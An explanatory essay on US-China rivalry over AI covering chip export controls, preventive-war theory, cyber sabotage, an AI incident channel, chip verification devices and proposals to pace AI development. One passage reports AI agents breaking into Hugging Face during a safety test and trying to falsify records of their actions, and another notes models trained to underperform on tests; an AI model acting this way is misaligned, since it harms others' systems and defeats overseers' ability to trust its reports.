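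Of China's responses, its limits on buying Nvidia's chips are the least like retaliation, because they came after American concessions. China had promoted its own chip industry long before 2022 and would probably have steered some purchases towards Huawei anyway. American policy made the shift to domestic chips more urgent, because Chinese companies saw from Washington's reversals on the H20 how quickly they could lose their supply.

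The robot controls that China announced on 30 November 2026 are harder to classify. They cover certain legged robots and their joints, software and technology. From 29 December, exporters will need a licence to send these to any country. The US had already banned new foreign models of humanoid and four-legged robots in July, as UA.News reports. China's Commerce Ministry said that armies could use the machines for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that it had told some foreign governments about the controls in advance (Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026)). The advance notice suggests that China had planned the controls and was not quickly replying to the chip rule.

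China has potential leverage over American makers of humanoid robots because its parts are much cheaper. UA.News cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the motors and joints for a humanoid robot cost about $22,000 from China in 2025 and $58,000 from elsewhere. But China's new rules exempt many two-legged robots and cover only powerful joints designed for the controlled machines, so American makers can probably still buy much of what they need. If China meant the rules to punish the United States for the November chip rule, they are a fairly mild punishment.

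## Do these measures make war more likely?

China has so far responded to the American controls by requiring export licences and opening antitrust cases, not by using force. This is somewhat reassuring, but the record covers only a few years. Most people who worry about war are thinking of a later stage, when one country seems about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. They fear a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as distinct from a pre-emptive attack, which aims to forestall an attack that seems imminent.

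### Why fight a rival before it grows stronger?

War is so destructive that two governments that could foresee the outcome should both prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why they sometimes fight anyway. One reason is the commitment problem, in which a state that expects to grow weaker may fight now because its rival cannot credibly promise restraint later.

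Suppose two states divide an income of 100 a year for ten years. If they fight, the winner keeps all the remaining income, and the war costs each side 100. The stronger state has a 60% chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 1,000 − 100 = 500 to it. After the first year, its chance of winning will fall to 20%. A war would then be worth only 0.2 × 900 − 100 = 80 to it, so its rival would have no reason to leave it more than 80 of the later income. Even if the rival gave up all of the first year's income, peace would bring the stronger state only 180, compared with 500 from fighting now.

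Both would do better if the declining state kept 55 a year throughout, since it would get 550 and its rival 450, compared with 500 and 300 if they fought. The rival would promise this, but a year later it would have every reason to break its promise, and no court could stop it. The declining state therefore fights, even though neither side has misunderstood the other. It would not fight if each side lost 600 in a war, as nuclear powers might, because fighting would then be worth nothing and almost any peace would be better.

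Which country is declining depends on what one measures. China's economy and armed forces have grown for decades, but McGuire forecasts that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia in computing power. If Chinese leaders came to believe that compute decides national power, they would see their own country as the one in decline.

Washington would find it hard to reassure rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. One difficulty is that American behaviour today is weak evidence of what Washington would do with far more power. The consequences of breaking a promise, such as a damaged reputation, might also seem trivial compared with the gains from dominance. Governments change too, as do the aims of the people in them. China saw a mild version of this when Washington allowed,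 stopped and again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip within four months.

Patell and Guest see some hope of reassuring Chinese leaders. Those leaders may doubt that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to gain one, or that it would use such an advantage against them. Each doubt reduces the reassurance they need, as would a belief that the advantage would be temporary.

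In the opposite case, the two rivals are nearly level. Chinese models were only about four to seven months behind American ones in 2026. If the first country to automate AI research could stay ahead for good, either government might fear losing, and knowing that the other was also afraid would give each a further reason to act first. Export controls cannot calm both sides here, because a longer American lead makes Washington less afraid of being overtaken but gives Beijing more reason to fear that it will never catch up.

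### Four conditions for a preventive attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out what would have to be true for such fears to lead to an attack. They identify four variables, which *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes from the version RAND published.

Leaders are more likely to attack if they think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, the country behind can hope to catch up. Chinese leaders don't seem to expect a sudden shift at present. Mazarr writes that most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual competition, with no moment of profound disadvantage approaching. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American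 Security (CNAS) finds in its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. Both are Americans interpreting Chinese views from outside, so this evidence is indirect.

A country also has less reason to attack if the attack would achieve little. By the earlier estimates, destroying half of a country's computing power would set it back by three to five months, a small gain for an act of war. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The chip controls make an American attack somewhat more effective, since China would struggle to replace the Nvidia chips it lost.

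The damage an attacker would suffer in return is probably the biggest obstacle to war. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI will not free any country from the danger of nuclear retaliation. A defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep their controls off networks, and an attacker could never rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, take more seriously the possibility that AGI could break nuclear deterrence. Fearon's argument is stronger for now, because a government that attacked would have to risk its cities on an untested technology.

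Finally, leaders must expect either a conflict with the rival anyway or intolerable demands from it once it is stronger. An American policy of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" could encourage that expectation in Beijing. The three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026 probably weakened that expectation.

Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely, but that a country would be more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The abstract of the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes this comparison for "preventive attacks" instead of preventive war, a wider category because an attack might stay limited. These are judgements from theory and scenarios, since nobody has observed a completed race to AGI and so nobody can measure how often such races lead to war.

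The country ahead may be more likely to attack than the country behind, contrary to the common view that the one behind would attack out of desperation. A country that already had AGI would know what it could do, while one still waiting for a rival's breakthrough would have to guess. The leader might also have new weapons that made an attack seem less risky. On this view, export controls could even reduce the risk of war, but only while they worked, because a leader that can hold its rival back by refusing to sell chips has less need to bomb data centres.

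The four conditions for an attack are each unlikely, but the first makes the others more likely. A leader convinced that AGI will decide everything is also more likely to think conflict inevitable, trust an optimistic war plan and accept terrible losses. If each condition had a 30% chance and they were independent, all four would hold less than 1% of the time. If the first raised the chance of each of the others to 60%, all four would hold more than 6% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a change of mind among a few leaders could affect the risk of an attack more than a new chip or missile.

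### Does cutting off chips resemble cutting off oil?

People who fear that economic pressure could provoke China often cite Japan in 1941. That July, Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina. The United States froze Japan's assets, and American officials then refused to release money for oil, which turned the freeze into an embargo. Japan had bought roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States and had reserves for about two years. Its navy would grow weaker every month while American shipyards built a larger fleet. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering while it seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

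Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, generalises from such cases in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). Liberals usually hold that trade promotes peace, and realists that dependence makes states nervous. Copeland argues that the effect depends on whether leaders expect trade to continue. A country that relies on imports has reason to keep the peace if it expects to go on buying them, but if it expects a rival to cut it off, it may attack even while it still has plenty.

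The theory fits the chip controls in one respect, because Chinese companies have learned that Washington can stop a product overnight. In most others China's position is much better than Japan's was:

- Oil is gone once a ship has burned it, while a chip works for years. A chip embargo slows growth, whereas an oil embargo would have brought Japan's navy to a halt.
- Japan had almost no oil of its own. Huawei may make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and Chinese companies can still rent some computing power abroad.
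- Japan had little that the United States badly needed. China has rare earths, which gave it a way to hit back without fighting.
- Beijing has itself held up H200s that Washington was willing to sell. In 1941 Tokyo would not have turned away American tankers.

The comparison is therefore a warning about a total cut-off with no prospect of relief, which the United States has not imposed. The MATCH Act would come closer to one by restricting most of the remaining DUV machines and their servicing. By Copeland's reasoning, the risk of war would depend as much on how long Beijing expected such restrictions to last as on how many machines it lost.

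### Do the controls give China more reason to attack Taiwan?

Japan went to war partly to seize what it could no longer buy. China could not do the same in Taiwan, because TSMC's factories depend on Dutch machines, American software and a steady supply of foreign parts and chemicals. Even if China captured the factories undamaged, it would soon be unable to run them.

China might still want to deny those factories to the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and its plants elsewhere could not quickly replace the ones in Taiwan. But the chips that American companies already owned would keep working. At its 2026 rate, Huawei would need about 26 years to make as much computing power as Nvidia makes in 2026. A war would also cut Huawei off from foreign memory and tools. Attacking Taiwan in 2026 would be a poor way for China to catch up in AI. It would look better by 2030 if Huawei reached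 the 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents a year in Epoch AI's optimistic forecast, because Huawei could then match Nvidia's 2026 output in one to two years.

Export controls also weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield", the protection it is thought to get from China's need for its chips. Huawei was once a major TSMC customer and would have lost that supply in a war, but the controls have already cut off most of it. Some of the shield remains, because Chinese manufacturers still import many ordinary Taiwanese chips, and Chinese AI companies use chips made in Taiwan when they rent Nvidia hardware abroad.

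The controls could also make war less likely. A shortage of compute could make China's armed forces less confident of winning, and a government waiting for its own chip industry to mature has a reason to postpone a war that would wreck its supply of chipmaking tools. Nobody has measured any of these opposing effects. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is far older than the AI industry, so the controls probably change its calculations only slightly, and it is unclear whether they make war more or less likely.

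### Would cyber sabotage lead to a larger conflict?

Stokes suggests that cyber sabotage of a Chinese AGI project might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also writes that, in an extreme case, the United States should consider military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before it is finished, while weighing the risk of a general war. According to the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, critics find the idea reckless. The more limited recommendation in CNAS's summary is an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene.

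The record of cyber operations gives Stokes some support. Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness catalogued operations between rival states for *Cyber Strategy* (2018) and found that serious escalation in the intensity or scope of a conflict was rare. One explanation, from Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan's "Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation" (2019), is that cyberattacks are slow to prepare and uncertain in effect, so a government that wants to hit back hard will rarely have a suitable one ready. Public opinion may also limit escalation. In survey experiments that Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published in 2019, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with the same effects.

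Governments have used cyberattacks to avoid more dangerous military action. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes, and the United States reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead.

But much of this calm may exist because most operations do little harm. Sabotage that stopped a vital programme would have to do far more harm, and the victim would have more reason to retaliate. Governments also tend to avoid operations they think likely to start a war, so the record contains few of them and is weak evidence of how a victim would respond to one.

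The closest precedent is Stuxnet, a worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment programme. Iran is widely believed to have retaliated with cyberattacks on American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco in 2012, but it did not use missiles, even though the programme was one of its most important. However, Iran was much weaker than its attackers, had no nuclear weapons, and learned what had happened only after its enrichment had recovered. China would be in a much stronger position, and might be choosing its response while the damage was still spreading.

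Repeated sabotage would add to the danger of war. If 200 operations had passed without a war, the record would still be consistent with a risk of up to about 1.5% per operation. At 1.5%, fifty more operations would have a better than even chance of causing at least one war. The true risk is probably much lower, but a record without war cannot guarantee that a long campaign would avoid one.

### How could a war start by mistake?

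Espionage and sabotage both begin with a break-in, so a company that discovers intruders early may not be able to tell which they are planning. Analysts sometimes infer the purpose from the target. In February 2024, American agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, had entered American infrastructure networks to prepare for disruption in a crisis. Water and power systems hold few secrets worth such effort, so espionage was an unlikely explanation. This reasoning doesn't work for a frontier AI developer, which is an excellent target for both espionage and sabotage. During a crisis, a government might decide that it was too dangerous to assume the intruders were only spying.

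*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes other ways governments could misjudge each other. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its systems, so both could expect to win. Faster automated weapons would leave leaders less time to notice such an error. Leaders who feared a disarming first strike could also be quick to fire, even if the fear was unfounded.

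Export controls also make it harder for American officials to judge whether China is close to a breakthrough. The controls give Chinese companies a reason to hide smuggled chips and to rent others through intermediaries.

Experts disagree about whether a faster race would reduce the danger. In Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous and that faster, more open development could shorten it. Miles Brundage answers that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, and a government that thinks it is racing for its survival has good reason for secrecy. In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that leaders will act on their beliefs about AGI, whether or not those beliefs are true. Uncertainty can strengthen the pressure for preventive action, but it can also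 discourage leaders from taking great risks over an unclear danger, according to the abstract reposted as RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*.

### What do game models and exercises add?

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a single choice that two identical countries make at the same time. Each can develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risks. The model assumes that exactly one country will succeed, that it will benefit more than the other, and that AGI from an accelerated programme is riskier.

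In a simplified version with invented numbers, the winner gains 100 and the other country gains 20. Each country has an even chance of winning if both make the same effort, and an 80% chance if it alone accelerates. If an accelerated programme wins, both countries suffer the same harm.

| | Payoffs if the harm is 15 | Payoffs if the harm is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
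| Only one accelerates | 72 for it, 24 for the other | 44 for it, −4 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 45 each | 10 each |

With a harm of 15, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 45 when they could have had 60 if both were careful. With a harm of 50, a country should be careful if it trusts its rival to be careful, but should accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate, because 10 is better than −4. This matches the RAND report's main result that a large enough danger makes cooperation more stable without guaranteeing it.

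The model assumes that the countries can choose only how fast to develop AI and that neither can attack the other. Its result therefore explains why they might race, but is not direct evidence about war.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, adds sabotage. In Root's basic game, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does best by sabotaging the other. He then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the situation less stable. Repeated rounds often help players cooperate, because each can threaten to stop if the other cheats. They probably don't help here because a breakthrough could end the game before anyone had time to punish cheating. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.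 He shows that fairly simple incentives could produce mutual sabotage, but not that the real governments have those incentives.

RAND has also run exercises in which people respond to an imagined crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one about the development of AGI. Players who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, including checks that might catch a mistake. This is weak evidence because the players risked nothing, but it comes from observed behaviour and fits Burdette and Demelash's first condition.

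In another exercise, described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. A government that blamed the wrong attacker could retaliate against a country that had no part in the attack.

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise that dealt more directly with the dispute over Taiwan. Its scenario began in the summer of 2027, with Chinese forces effectively quarantining the island and American intelligence detecting preparations for a cyberattack. Members of two House committees played Washington, while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The agent may imitate what China has done before, but none of those operations can show how Beijing would respond to an attack on an AI programme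 it considered vital.

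## What would make these tools less dangerous?

Several of the routes to war described above start with a misunderstanding, as when a government mistakes spies for saboteurs or blames the wrong country for an attack. Better communication takes little effort and could make such mistakes rarer, but it would not remove a country's fear of falling permanently behind. Removing that fear calls for harder measures, such as promises of restraint, stronger defences or limits that both sides can check.

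### A channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have talked about AI risks on and off since 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Sullivan told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Later that year the two countries did agree to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The Trump administration showed little interest in more talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

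When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what the governments would tell each other (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

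After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Nobody has publicly defined "major", and the pledge would not restrict a cyberattack approved by an officer. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions a wider agreement, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes only a promise of more cooperation, with no major breakthrough. In early December it was still unclear whether the incident channel was working.

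Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely reason for the two governments to use the channel would be an AI agent from one country breaking into websites in the other. In July nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test, and tried to falsify the record of what they had done. Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, then agree with the other on which ones were serious enough to pass on. Reports might also come late, since by its own account OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, which ended on 13 July.

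Suppose a Chinese hospital loses its computers and investigators trace the intrusion to American AI agents. Chinese officials could use the channel to ask whether Washington was responsible. If it was an accident, American officials could say so, name the company, confirm that it had stopped the agents and help find any other systems the agents had entered. But a guilty government would probably say the same. If Chinese officials thought there was a 50% chance that the attack was deliberate, and expected an innocent government always to deny it and a guilty one to deny it nine times in ten, a denial would lower their estimate only to 47%.

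Evidence would help much more. If an innocent government could supply convincing logs in 80% of cases and a guilty one could fake them in 10%, receiving such logs would lower the estimated chance of guilt to 11%. Logs also reveal how a company's systems work, and Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The channel is therefore better suited to accidents than to covert sabotage, which the attacker would not want to explain. McGuire told a panel that September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow.

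### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes that both governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, the opposite of MAIM's threat to sabotage them. He admits that a promise alone would settle little because the two governments trust each other too little. He also recommends better intelligence on Chinese AI, enough investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind, and above all resilience, which includes dispersed and hardened data centres, stronger cyber defences, and infrastructure that keeps working during a disruption.

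He thinks this would be enough because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single advance would let one country disarm the other. He also argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because peace then depended on the ability to retaliate.

Two parts of his plan conflict. He wants Washington to know as much as possible about China's projects, but he also recommends hiding and dispersing data centres. If China did the same, American intelligence would know less, and each government would have more reason to suspect the other of running a secret project. The promise would also leave in place export controls, the measure Washington actually uses against Beijing.

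Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy would protect the American AI industry from disruption and develop defences against weapons a rival's AI might produce. They say its aim is to let the country avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, not to win the race or slow it. This addresses the fear behind a preventive attack, but the defences would have to be very good. In the earlier example, a state went to war because its chance of winning was about to fall from 60% to 20%. If its rival gave up all of the first year's income, that state would choose peace only if its chance stayed above about 56%. Defences that limited the fall to 40% would not prevent the war.

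Anyone who mainly fears losing control of AI, as MIRI does, would object that Rideout lets the AI race continue. Defences against a foreign attack may also offer limited protection against a country's own AI systems.

### Checking what a chip is used for

A promise to limit AI would be worth more if each side could check it without sending inspectors into the other's laboratories. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device for this. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second processor, and everything going into or out of the chip would pass through that processor. The second processor would record the chip's work and sign statements about it with a secret key. If someone tampered with the enclosure, a separate circuit, which nobody could trigger remotely, would erase the key and could also ruin the chip by blowing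 microscopic fuses.

Suppose two countries agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand chips like those in the opening section's example would reach that limit in about 290 days, and 100,000 would reach it in 29. The processors would add up the operations that all the chips had performed on a model and sign a statement that the total was below the limit, without revealing to the other country the exact total or how the developer had trained the model. A developer might cheat by splitting one run into two, so the processors could encrypt the weights and attach the total so far before the weights left the enclosure. They could also enforce the limit by stopping the training when it reached the limit.

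Parts of this technology exist. Some AI chips offer confidential computing, which encrypts data in the hardware and supports some checks on what the chip is doing. When Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, confidential computing did not yet work for jobs that used several chips, though Nvidia had suggested its next generation would support them. The full device was still a proposal, and they expected early versions to compromise on security.

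An agreement would also have to deal with chips that lacked the device. If China hid 5% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's chips in 2026, it could reach 10²⁶ operations in about two months, assuming the chips worked as efficiently as Nvidia's. The limit would need regular revision too. If better algorithms triple the value of compute every year, then a year later a developer could train a model within the same limit that would previously have taken three times as much compute.

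Beijing would have good reason to distrust the proposal. The processor could block the chip unless its owner installed an update about every three months, so whoever issued the updates could shut down a data centre by withholding one. Chinese regulators have already alleged security risks in Nvidia's H20. Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design, have all parties monitor the supply chain, and let a group of governments jointly control the rules. This would make a back door much harder to hide. But if every update needed both governments' approval, either could stop the chips in both countries during a crisis.

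Washington would worry about Chinese laboratories taking the devices apart. An extracted key would let China sign false statements for that chip, and the same extraction method would probably work on others. American developers would also have to put the devices on their own chips and let China examine how manufacturers made them. If only the chips sold to China carried the devices, they would amount to another export control.

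Counting operations is also much easier than proving that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A developer can train a model to do badly on a test, and Petrie and colleagues say it would be very difficult to rule this out without exposing private details.

### Trading chips for verified limits

With a reliable device, Washington could sell China better chips and China could accept limits on how it used them. China would have less reason to fear being permanently behind, and the United States would learn more about Chinese AI than it does when developers smuggle chips or rent them through intermediaries. No announced result of the 2026 summits links chip sales to limits on AI. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

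Such a deal would be lopsided because if Washington delivered a million H200s and China abandoned its promise the next day, Washington could not take the chips back, and they would keep working for years. The mineral truce avoided this problem because each government had only suspended a rule and could restore it.

Selling the chips in batches would limit the loss if China broke the agreement. If it did so after two of ten batches, it would keep 200,000 chips. However, the threat to stop deliveries would weaken as fewer batches remained and as Huawei's own production grew.

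Petrie and colleagues describe a stronger safeguard, in which a chip would not run certain large jobs unless its owner held a current licence. If the agreement collapsed, the licences would run out and the chips could no longer train frontier models. That would make the sale largely reversible, but it would also give Washington the power over Chinese data centres that Beijing fears. The design can permanently permit some uses, so a compromise might guarantee ordinary use of AI models and require licences only for very large training runs. Even then Beijing might refuse, since it has held back H200s that came with much weaker conditions.

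The United States could instead offer China access to an American model through sealed devices located there. The devices would keep the weights secret and prevent anyone from removing the safeguards, and the agreement could make this access irrevocable. China would still depend on the United States for the next model, and if the seal failed, China would also get the weights.

### Using a lead to slow down

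Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to use the American lead to make AI development slower and safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for doing so now because AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because he fears that a more capable swarm than the one that attacked Hugging Face could cause a catastrophe. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would let researchers greatly reduce the danger. Under his plan, each company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

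Amodei would keep the export controls throughout. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. Sullivan used almost the same words in 2022, but he did not propose using the lead to slow down. Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls for safety talks with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

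The American lead may be too short to allow a slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers could not follow American ones, for instance by distilling their models or adopting methods that had already worked. Slower American progress would therefore probably slow China too, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also argues.

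| China's speed during that year | China's lag at the end, in months of normal progress |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 0.5 |
| Three-quarters speed | 3.5 |
| Half speed | 6.5 |

If China kept going at full speed, the United States would use up nearly its whole lead to gain six months, well short of the year or two that Amodei wants. ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to use up part of the lead, but probably not all of it. That forecast depends on Chinese developers finding few new methods of their own, but DeepSeek has found several.

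American companies could also finish models at the usual pace but test them for longer before release. ChinaTalk suggests that this might preserve the lead, since Chinese developers would have to wait longer to learn from the models. But later releases would not slow development inside the companies, and the Hugging Face attack began during a test inside OpenAI.

From Beijing, the plan can look like an attempt to hold China down in the name of safety. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes Global Times as saying that the plan would curb Chinese AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) questioned Anthropic's earlier call for a slowdown, made in June, because the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days before. In a letter to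 The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci accepts that the export controls may be sound but thinks China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a grave danger. He would put more emphasis on what both countries stand to lose.

The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* bases a similar objection on a game model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In one of the model's outcomes, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. According to the article, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it gets fewer chips. The article criticizes Amodei for devoting three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

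Export controls look more useful in a simpler calculation. Suppose sprinting gives the follower a 40% chance of a prize worth 100 and a 10% chance of a disaster that would lose it 200. It expects to gain 40 and lose 20, so it sprints. It would stop if controls cut its chance of winning to 15%, or if it concluded from incident data that the chance of disaster was 25%. But controls might also make the follower more afraid of being dominated, and so more eager to win. If the prize then seemed worth 150, a 15% chance of winning would give an expected gain of 22.5, which is more than the expected loss of 20, and the follower would sprint again.

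The diplomatic record fits both views. Export controls dominated the 2024 talks in Switzerland. In November 2026, however, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety three days after Washington published its rule on renting chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). So the controls have not prevented modest safety talks, though agreeing to slow down would require much more of China.

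Each country would also have to check that the other was going slowly. Amodei cites the American-Soviet talks on limiting nuclear missiles. Satellites can count missiles, as The New Indian Express points out, but from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, and Anthropic has begun working with some. But The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Beijing has little reason to rely on inspectors hired by American companies, and Washington would want inspectors it trusted in Chinese companies. The American Conservative objects instead that strict rules would protect large companies like Anthropic from new competitors.

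*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump opposes slowing down and has said that "whoever wins AI wins". As long as that is American policy, Beijing has no reason to believe that a longer American lead would mean slower progress. A law that slowed American companies would do more to convince Beijing than an essay by one of their chief executives. Amodei's sequel proposes such a law, with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.
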